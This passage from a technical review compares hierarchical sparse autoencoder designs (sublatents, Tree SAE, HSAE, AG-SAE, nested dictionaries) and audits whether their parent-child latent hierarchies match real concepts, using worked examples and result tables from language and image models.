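They trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a TopK autoencoder at every width they tried, with little extra computation. But the new design could also use more active units. Both had 32 active latents at the top level, and the new design could add a sublatent to each, for up to 64 in total. The largest version they illustrate has about 16,000 general latents with 16 sublatents each,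 or about 262,000 sublatents. The improvement shows that the extra capacity is useful, but not that a hierarchy uses the same number of active units more efficiently.

The first-letter test avoids part of this problem because it measures how a dictionary represents one concept. The design showed less absorption than the TopK autoencoder, and its absorption rose more slowly with width. Muchane and colleagues did not compare it with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which also reduces absorption.

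They also looked for duplicate latents across languages, such as separate ones for an English and a French full stop. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. They counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two sets, which also gives the number shared.

| Languages | Shared of 8, TopK | Shared of 8, with sublatents |
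|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| English and Spanish | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| English and German | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| French and Spanish | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| French and German | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Spanish and German | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The gain is modest but consistent. If the count includes only top-level latents, some of the gain may come from moving the difference between languages into sublatents. The design would then be working as intended, separating the general concept from its variants, but the dictionary would not contain less duplication overall.

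The examples look like hierarchies. One general latent fired on words about marriage and had sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another represented the San Francisco Bay Area and had a sublatent for Stanford, which is part of the region rather than a kind of it.

The size of the subspace limits how many siblings the design can separate evenly. With 16 sublatents, the subspace has four dimensions. That is exactly enough for five evenly spaced siblings, such as dog, cat, horse, bird and fish, to form a simplex, but 16 would need 15 dimensions.

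### A tree that changes during training

The sublatents above have a fixed parent from the start. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues let the dictionary revise some of these assignments during training. They divide the latents into levels. Each latent has one parent, which can be any latent on an earlier level or an artificial root that is always on. A child can fire only if its parent does:

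$$f_i^*=\begin{cases}f_i & \text{if the parent is the root or } f_{parent(i)}^*>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $\hat a_t$ is the part of the reconstruction that comes from level $t$, the loss for a tree with $L$ levels is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\lVert a-\sum_{t=1}^{l}\hat a_t\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

plus a term that revives silent latents. This is the Matryoshka loss, with each prefix ending where a level ends. The new parts are the gate and the way children get their parents.

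The gate rules out full absorption within a parent-child pair, because the "dog" latent can't fire unless its parent, "animal", also fires. But the gate only requires the parent's activation to be above zero, so "animal" could fire at 0.01 while "dog" supplied the other 0.99 of the parent direction. The loss discourages this partial absorption, because the first level would then reconstruct dogs badly by itself.

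A child with an unsuitable parent may never fire, and training can't improve a child that never fires. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign dead children every few thousand steps. They give each possible parent $p$ a capacity $C_p$, which is the total loss on the inputs where it fires. If $p$ has $k_p$ children, each child's share is $C_p/k_p$, and they aim to make the smallest share as large as possible. They prove that giving each child in turn to the parent with the highest $C_p/(k_p+1)$ achieves this. For example, if four children are divided among three parents with capacities 12, 6 and 2, the first parent gets three children, the second gets one, and the third gets none.

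Only child latents that have not activated for more than 10 million tokens are reassigned. Halfway through training, any that are still dead move to the root, where no gate restricts them. In a test with four levels, reassignment reduced the share of dead third-level latents from 8% to almost zero. In the main experiments, however, Cao and colleagues revived dead latents only on the first level, because this improved reconstruction. They list the high number of dead latents as a limitation.

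The assignment rule doesn't depend on what the latents mean. A latent that fires often accumulates a large loss and so receives many children, whether or not it represents a general concept.

### When coverage finds the wrong parent

Researchers usually look for parents in a finished dictionary by measuring activation coverage. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$, this is

$$\frac{\text{inputs on which both } p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}}{\text{inputs on which } c \text{ fires}} .$$

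A value close to 1 suggests that the child implies the parent. Cao and colleagues argue that high coverage is necessary but not sufficient, and support this with latents from their own dictionaries.

One is a "PCA feature", a latent whose decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activations. Latent 3098 in a four-level dictionary fired on 20% of the test tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet it had perfect coverage of many specific latents. The paper attributes this to how often it fires, but frequency alone doesn't explain it, because a latent that fired on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of any other latent's firings. The gate probably contributes, because it forces perfect coverage for every assigned child, and the assignment rule gives the most children to latents that fire often.

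The other example is latent 1343, which fired on words about time such as "today" and "morning". Judged by coverage, one of its children fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The "time" latent fired on those words too, but only weakly. The gate may have encouraged this pairing as well. If training assigned the child to "time", the child could learn only from tokens on which "time" fired, but even weak, accidental firings would have been enough. The problem also occurs outside gated dictionaries. In a Matryoshka dictionary, one of two latents with coverage above 0.98 was unrelated to its supposed parent.

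Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and treat the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child concept. The score for a pair with decoder directions $d_p$ and $d_c$ is

$$S=\min\big(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\big).$$

Both latents must therefore help to reconstruct the child concept. The "time" latent passed with two children about specific times, one of them Monday, but scored much lower with the political child.

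The running example shows what each condition detects. Assume the specific parts of the five animals are orthogonal unit vectors. The table compares two choices for $d_c^*$: the direction of the dog activation, and the linear classifier that separates dogs from all other inputs with the widest margin.

| Parent and child latents | Coverage | $S$ with the dog activation | $S$ with the classifier |
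|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" ($v$) and "dog" ($r$) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| "Animal" ($v$) and absorbing "dog" ($v+r$) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Whole cat and whole dog | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Coverage detects absorption, but the reconstruction score doesn't, since its values are the same in the first two rows. The last column shows a weakness of probes. Cats and horses also contain $v$, so $v$ barely helps distinguish dogs from everything else, and the classifier gives it little weight. A real parent can therefore have a low score.

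In their main test, Cao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using ranks instead of scores. A pair passes if both decoder directions are among the dictionary's five best matches to the probe. In the running example, "animal" would still rank second behind "dog". Rank can't replace coverage, however, because an unrelated latent can also rank highly. For the "Monday" probe, the second-ranked latent fired on prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", and the "time" latent came third. Coverage excludes such a match because a latent for prefixes doesn't fire every time the text mentions Monday.

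Cao and colleagues also claim to prove that the gate and the loss together lead to a high reconstruction score. Their proof covers only inputs on which the child fires, and it allows either both latents to align with the child concept or the parent to learn that concept by itself. In the second case, the parent reconstructs everything at the first level, so the loss is zero, the child has nothing left to reconstruct, and $S$ can be zero. Having to reconstruct cats and horses as well stops an "animal" latent from turning into "dog", but the proof doesn't cover those inputs. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that trained trees still contain pairs that fail the condition.

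### Scores for the tree

Cao and colleagues trained four designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, mostly with 24,576 latents and an average of 32 to 80 active. The Tree SAE and Matryoshka dictionaries had two or four levels of the same sizes, with almost the same number of active latents per level.

| | TopK | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption and splitting | Worse than Matryoshka | Low | Worst | Low |
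| Overlap between decoder directions | Higher than Tree SAE | Lowest | Highest | Slightly above Matryoshka |
| Reconstruction | Worse than Tree SAE | Worse than Tree SAE | Best | Second |
| Automated interpretability score | Competitive | High | Lowest | High |
| Pairs that pass the rank test | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Most |

The tree adds little to what the Matryoshka loss achieves on absorption. Its clearest advantages are better reconstruction and more parent-child pairs that pass the rank test. To find these pairs, the researchers sampled 100 parents from the half of each dictionary that fired more often. In the Tree SAE, they used either the assigned children or those with the highest coverage. The assigned children passed slightly more often, but both methods found more valid pairs than choosing children by coverage did in the other designs. So the tree seems to change which latents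 the dictionary learns, not only how researchers find the pairs.

At about 6,000 latents, the Tree SAE also had less absorption, splitting and overlap than Matryoshka, but at about 49,000 the two were similar on these measures. All these scores come from one layer of one small model, and the researchers devised the rank test themselves.

### What each design assumes

| | Tree penalty | Matching pursuit | Sublatents | Tree SAE |
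|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Fixed before training | None | Fixed positions | Dead children can move |
| Parents per child | One | None recorded | One | One, or the root |
| Levels | Any number, chosen in advance | None | Two | Chosen in advance, two or four in tests |
| Can siblings fire together? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can a child fire without its parent? | Yes, at a cost | Yes | No | No |

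The rule that only one sublatent can fire suits dog and cat, but not every group of sublatents. One general latent for airports had sublatents for US airports and for airport size. A text about a small airport in Ohio should activate both, but the autoencoder can use only one. Tree SAE allows siblings to fire together, and Cao and colleagues report that they did so less than 3% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that the siblings represent different cases. But rare latents seldom fire together even when they are independent, so the low rate is not strong evidence that the siblings exclude each other.

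Two levels are also too few for a chain such as animal, mammal and dog. With sublatents, "mammal" must either share the lower level with "dog" or become a separate top-level latent with no recorded link to "animal". A Tree SAE with enough levels can represent the chain because child latents can have children.

Each latent in a tree has only one parent, which is a problem for concepts that belong under more than one. A latent for capital L could go under "starts with L" or "upper case". If it is placed under "starts with L", "upper case" can still fire alongside it, but nothing in the tree structure prevents the capital-L latent from absorbing "upper case". The dictionary would need a second copy of the capital-L latent to record both links.

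Exceptions also affect the gated designs more. If "dog" also fires on hot dogs, where no animal is present, a gate leaves three options. The "dog" latent can fail to fire and leave an error, "animal" can fire falsely, or "dog" can no longer be placed under "animal". In the running example, a parent that fired on every hot dog would cover "dog" perfectly, although a tenth of the "dog" cases involved no animal. A gate can therefore make an implication look strict in the dictionary when it only usually holds in the text.

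## Whether the recovered hierarchies match real concepts

A gate can guarantee that a parent latent fires whenever its child does, but not that the parent represents a more general concept. Grandien and colleagues set requirements for both properties and used them to compare six kinds of dictionary trained on images.

### Seven requirements

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | A person can recognise the concept behind each latent |
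| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | The children of one parent resemble each other |
| Activation implication | When a child fires, its parent fires too |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, the parent usually fires at least as strongly |
| Frequent refinement | When a parent fires, at least one child usually does |
| Conditional correlation | The parent fires more strongly when its children do |

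Grandien and colleagues measure the first three with image embeddings, the vectors that an image model produces. A latent's monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on both. A child counts as more specific than its parent if its score is higher. A latent that fires on random images also has a low score, so noise looks like abstraction on this measure.

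The other four depend only on activations. If $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the activations of a parent and child, and $C(p)$ is the set of the parent's children, the scores are

$$s_{ai}=P(a_p>0\mid a_c>0),\qquad s_{ad}=P(a_p\ge a_c\mid a_p>0,\;a_c>0),$$

$$s_{rf}=P\big(\max_{c\in C(p)}a_c>0\;\big|\;a_p>0\big),\qquad s_{cc}=\rho_s\big(a_p,\;\max_{c\in C(p)}a_c\big).$$

Here $\rho_s$ is the rank correlation over all inputs with at least one active child. The first score, activation coverage, measures implication. The others measure dominance, refinement and correlation. An invented set of seven images shows how the scores work.

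| Image | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Animal" fires on three of the four dog images and both cat images, so the implication scores are 0.75 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". It is at least as strong as the child on two of the three images where it fires with "dog" and one of the two where it fires with "cat", so the dominance scores are 0.67 and 0.50. A child fires on five of the six images where "animal" fires, so the refinement score is 0.83. The correlation is −1 because the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Image 4 looks like full absorption. The decline across images 1 to 3 looks like partial absorption, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption.

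Dominance and correlation both depend on more than absorption. In the first-letter experiments, the part specific to "short" was about eight times as long as its S part. With unit-length decoders, even a perfect dictionary would therefore fail the dominance test on "short", because the S latent should be much weaker than the latent specific to "short".

The correlation between the latents also depends on the correlation between the features' strengths. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have strengths $x_0$ and $x_1$ with equal variance and correlation $\rho$. If the "dog" latent absorbs a share $\delta$, the "animal" latent fires at $x_0-\delta x_1$, as long as this stays positive. The two latents are then positively correlated whenever $\rho>\delta$. A positive score therefore doesn't rule out some absorption, and a score of zero can occur without absorption if the strengths are independent.

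### Building the graphs

The six designs were a standard TopK autoencoder, the nested dictionary, matching pursuit, Muchane and colleagues' sublatents, and two others. The fifth nests the sparsity limit instead of the dictionary, so it must reconstruct an image from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. The sixth divides the latents into fixed groups and penalises activity less in the smaller groups. All six had about 6,144 latents, and the evaluation kept only the 64 strongest on each input.

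Grandien and colleagues trained the designs on three image encoders. CLIP was trained to match images with text, DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and a separate 500,000 to evaluate them. Gemma-4 produces 280 activations per image, one for each patch, so they used only 50,000 images for the graphs and 70,000 for the evaluation.

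Only the sublatent design comes with its own graph. For the others, they used a method from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*. It calculates how often a possible parent $i$ fires with a child $j$, and gives more weight to inputs on which the child is strong:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{x:\,a_i>0,\,a_j>0}a_j(x)}{\sum_{x:\,a_j>0}a_j(x)} .$$

Grandien and colleagues drew a link if this value was at least 0.9. They then removed small isolated groups, latents with more than about 300 children (such latents often fire on everything), and links that only repeated a longer path.

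This method selects links for the behaviour that some of the scores measure. In the invented table, $C$ is 1 for "cat" but $7/13\approx0.54$ for "dog", so the graph leaves out the link to "dog". The average implication score then rises from 0.88 to 1, while refinement falls from 0.83 to 0.33. In such a graph, full absorption appears mainly as missing links. The standard TopK dictionary had a low refinement score, and missing children could be part of the reason.

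### Mostly shallow graphs

The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP. The last column is the number of links divided by the number of latents that have a parent.

| Design | Latents in graph | Maximum depth | Latents at depth 3 or more | Parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Fixed groups | 974 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Nested dictionary | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.8 |
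| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 | 2.1 |
| Sublatents | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – | – |

Most of the graphs had essentially two levels. Nested sparsity produced the only graph with many latents below the second level, and that graph had high refinement scores. However, about 1,700 of its latents had a sibling that was active on more than half of the images on which either fired. These near-duplicates were most common below the top level, while the clear increase in specificity came between the first and second levels. Some of the extra depth may therefore come from redundant latents rather than finer concepts.

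Even without hierarchical training, the standard TopK dictionary had specific children under abstract parents, and siblings were similar to each other. The nested dictionary had almost eliminated first-letter absorption in a language model, but its monosemanticity and abstractness scores on CLIP were close to random. Keeping a parent latent active is evidently not enough to make its links meaningful.

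The sublatent design did worst on abstractness. Its children were almost always less specific than their parents by this measure, and the images that activated them often had nothing recognisable in common. In one example, the parent activated on images of kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

Sublatents may still work on text, where Muchane and colleagues found readable examples. Grandien and colleagues gave the sublatent design only 361 general latents, to match the other designs in total size, and 32 of them fire on each image. On average, each general latent therefore fires on about 9% of images, which makes it hard for its 16 sublatents to divide those images into clear concepts. Muchane and colleagues' largest example had about 16,000 general latents.

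Costa and colleagues had interpreted the low overlap between matching pursuit latents as a sign of hierarchy, so the empty graph for this design is informative. If its dictionary contained latents for $v$ and $r_{dog}$, both would fire on dogs and the graph would link them. Grandien and colleagues found no such links on CLIP, and even very low thresholds produced only a tiny graph. When they linked latents by similarity instead, the graph contained 504 latents, but the parent was more abstract than the child in only 3% of the links. On Gemma-4, two of three runs produced a single parent with its children.

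Partial absorption appeared in every design that had a graph. The average correlation between parents and children was positive in each, but many parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly. The main results were similar for all three encoders, so the encoder's training is unlikely to be the only cause. Changing the 0.9 threshold didn't much affect the ranking of designs, although every graph built this way is biased towards latents that fire together.

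### "Birds" and "pool"

One graph, from the nested-sparsity design on CLIP, contained a "birds" latent with various kinds of bird below it. "Chicken" had roosters, hens and eggs below it, though an egg counts as a specific aspect of a chicken rather than a kind of chicken. The graph also placed angels under birds, probably because angels have wings and feathers.

In another example, a "pool" latent had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A person arranging these by meaning would not put billiards and ponds under the same parent. CLIP learned from captions, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared word.

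This is a mistake if the graph is meant as a taxonomy of objects, but it could be right as a description of CLIP, because the model may represent what these images have in common. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so if its graphs had no "pool" parent, that would support the explanation. Grandien and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Some parents made sense under neither interpretation. The graph placed moons, plants and other birds under one latent for birds in flight. Wittenmayer and colleagues had warned about such links. An image of a cow often contains a field, so a dictionary trained on whole images may link the two even though neither is a kind of the other. For this reason, Wittenmayer and colleagues calculated $C$ from small patches. Grandien and colleagues used whole-image embeddings for CLIP and DINOv2, so some of their poor links may come from objects merely appearing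 together.

On ImageNet, a collection of labelled images with a known class hierarchy, the embedding-based scores rated the child class as more specific than its parent in 94% of the links. This supports using these scores for clean, human-made categories. But it doesn't show how well they handle noisy latents, and it doesn't test the four activation scores.

### What human raters and language models judged

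Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of linked latents from a nested dictionary trained on CLIP patches. Across about 1,000 latents with five raters each, the raters found most pairs "mostly" or "fully" related. But a cow and a field are related too, so a high rating doesn't establish that one concept is the parent of the other. They tested the direction of the links separately by giving a language model the most strongly activating images. Its answers matched the direction of the link in 80% of cases, but this figure covers only pairs already considered consistent and related.

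This is a better result for nested dictionaries than the near-random abstractness that Grandien and colleagues reported. Using patches instead of whole images may help, but Grandien and colleagues found similar trends with Gemma-4's patches. The two audits also measure different things, since one is based on the similarity of images and the other on a model's answers about pairs that passed a filter.

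The first audits on text used dictionaries for embeddings of whole documents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows families of latents and the rate at which each child fires with its parent. According to Grandien and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* also compares this rate with how often the children fire together. In the running example, parent and child would often fire together, and siblings never would. Grandien and colleagues don't assume that siblings never fire together, so their scores test implication but not exclusion.

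*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies a design called HSAE to the language model Gemma-2-2B. HSAE trains four dictionaries of increasing size, each of which reconstructs the whole activation. Every latent below the top level can have one parent in the next smaller dictionary, and an additional loss pulls the parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's. "Animal" and "dog" therefore belong to separate reconstructions and do not count towards the same limit on active latents.

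HSAE did better on three measures than separate dictionaries linked after training. The first two were how often a parent fires given its child, and the reverse. The third was the number of mismatches when predicting that a parent fires whenever any of its children does. Without the additional loss, the average number of mismatches rose from 21.3 to 29.7. However, that loss directly rewards agreement between parents and children, so these results mainly confirm that training worked as intended. Even 21 mismatches are many when about 50 latents fire at each level.

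Luo and colleagues also showed a language model examples from each pair and asked whether they formed a valid hierarchy. HSAE again did better than the separately trained dictionaries. This evidence is more independent because the model was not shown how often the latents fired together.

### Concepts with several parents

HSAE leaves 20% of child latents without a parent and allows the rest only one. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead learn the number of parents from the data. Their method, AG-SAE, repeatedly builds a graph from a dictionary and uses that graph to retrain the dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, about 65% of latents ended up with no links. Of those with a parent, 24% had more than one.

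Shen and colleagues compared the links with those from other designs. A language model read descriptions of the latents and judged whether each link made sense, without knowing which design had produced it. Two further tests checked whether each link held on new text and whether the child added information beyond its parents.

| Design | Sensible, one parent | Sensible, several parents | Passed all three tests |
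|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Standard dictionary, graph added later | 69% | 58% | 41% |
| HSAE | 57% | – | 51% |
| Nested dictionary, graph added later | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | – | 19% |

The standard dictionary had more valid links than HSAE or Tree SAE, the two designs that learn a tree during training. This agrees with Grandien and colleagues' result for TopK on images. The standard dictionary's graph came from a search over the same kinds of links that AG-SAE considers, so how researchers search for links may matter as much as how they train the dictionary. Tree SAE had the lowest absorption in this comparison, at 5%, but also the fewest valid links. Cao and colleagues found more valid pairs in Tree SAE than in its competitors, but they used their own test and a different model.

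AG-SAE's lead is less certain on the two further tests, because they resemble the criteria it uses to choose links. Shen and colleagues also tested it on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every set of parents. HSAE and Tree SAE recovered none of the two-parent sets, which a tree cannot represent, but they also found only two of the eight single parents. A standard dictionary recovered all 24 features, so finding the features does not by itself show how they are connected.

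The number of parents per child in a graph is, by itself, weak evidence that the hierarchy matches real concepts. Children in Grandien and colleagues' graphs averaged between 1.5 and 3.2 parents, except with sublatents. The fixed-group design had the highest average but was no better than TopK on most scores. Near-duplicate parents or a chance association can also give a child a second parent.

One of AG-SAE's criteria adds another difficulty. It requires the child's contribution to resemble the sum of its parents' contributions:

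$$S_{rep}=1-\frac{E\,\big\lVert a_cd_c-\sum_{p}a_pd_p\big\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert a_cd_c\rVert^2},$$

averaged over inputs on which the child fires. In the running example, a clean dictionary has "animal" as $v$ and "dog" as $r_{dog}$. These are at right angles, so the score is $1-2=-1$, and a positive threshold would reject the correct parent. If the "dog" latent were $v+r_{dog}$ and fired beside "animal", the score would be 0.5, although the reconstruction would then contain the animal part twice. The criterion therefore favours children that still carry their parents' directions. AG-SAE also has a step that moves those directions back to the parents, which reduces absorption but can lower this score.

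The best-documented example is a latent for "appellant" in legal text. Its three parents fire on language about appeals, on forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for the parties in a lawsuit. All three were active 91% of the time the child fired. The score was 0.55 with all three parents, but at most 0.45 with two and 0.25 with one.

A tree would have to discard two of these relations. But the child was also active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents fired, so it almost exactly marks their combination. This is close to feature composition, as with "red triangle". Adding the child still reduced the reconstruction error by a further 6% of the error with no latents, so it does not merely duplicate its parents.

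A strict tree is therefore a poor target for at least part of a dictionary, because some attributes cut across its branches. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) gives another example, in which a chain of overlapping groups of latents leads from computer science to mathematics. A tree that separates the two disciplines at the top would break this chain, but the paper presents only a few such cases.

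None of these audits tests whether a language model uses the links. Shen and colleagues intervened on Gemma-2-2B and found that removing AG-SAE's main latent for a first letter had a 21% larger effect than removing a standard dictionary's, but they tested individual letter latents rather than links. Testing the links for "appellant" would require removing each parent's direction separately and checking whether the model loses the corresponding knowledge about appeals, word forms or parties to a lawsuit.
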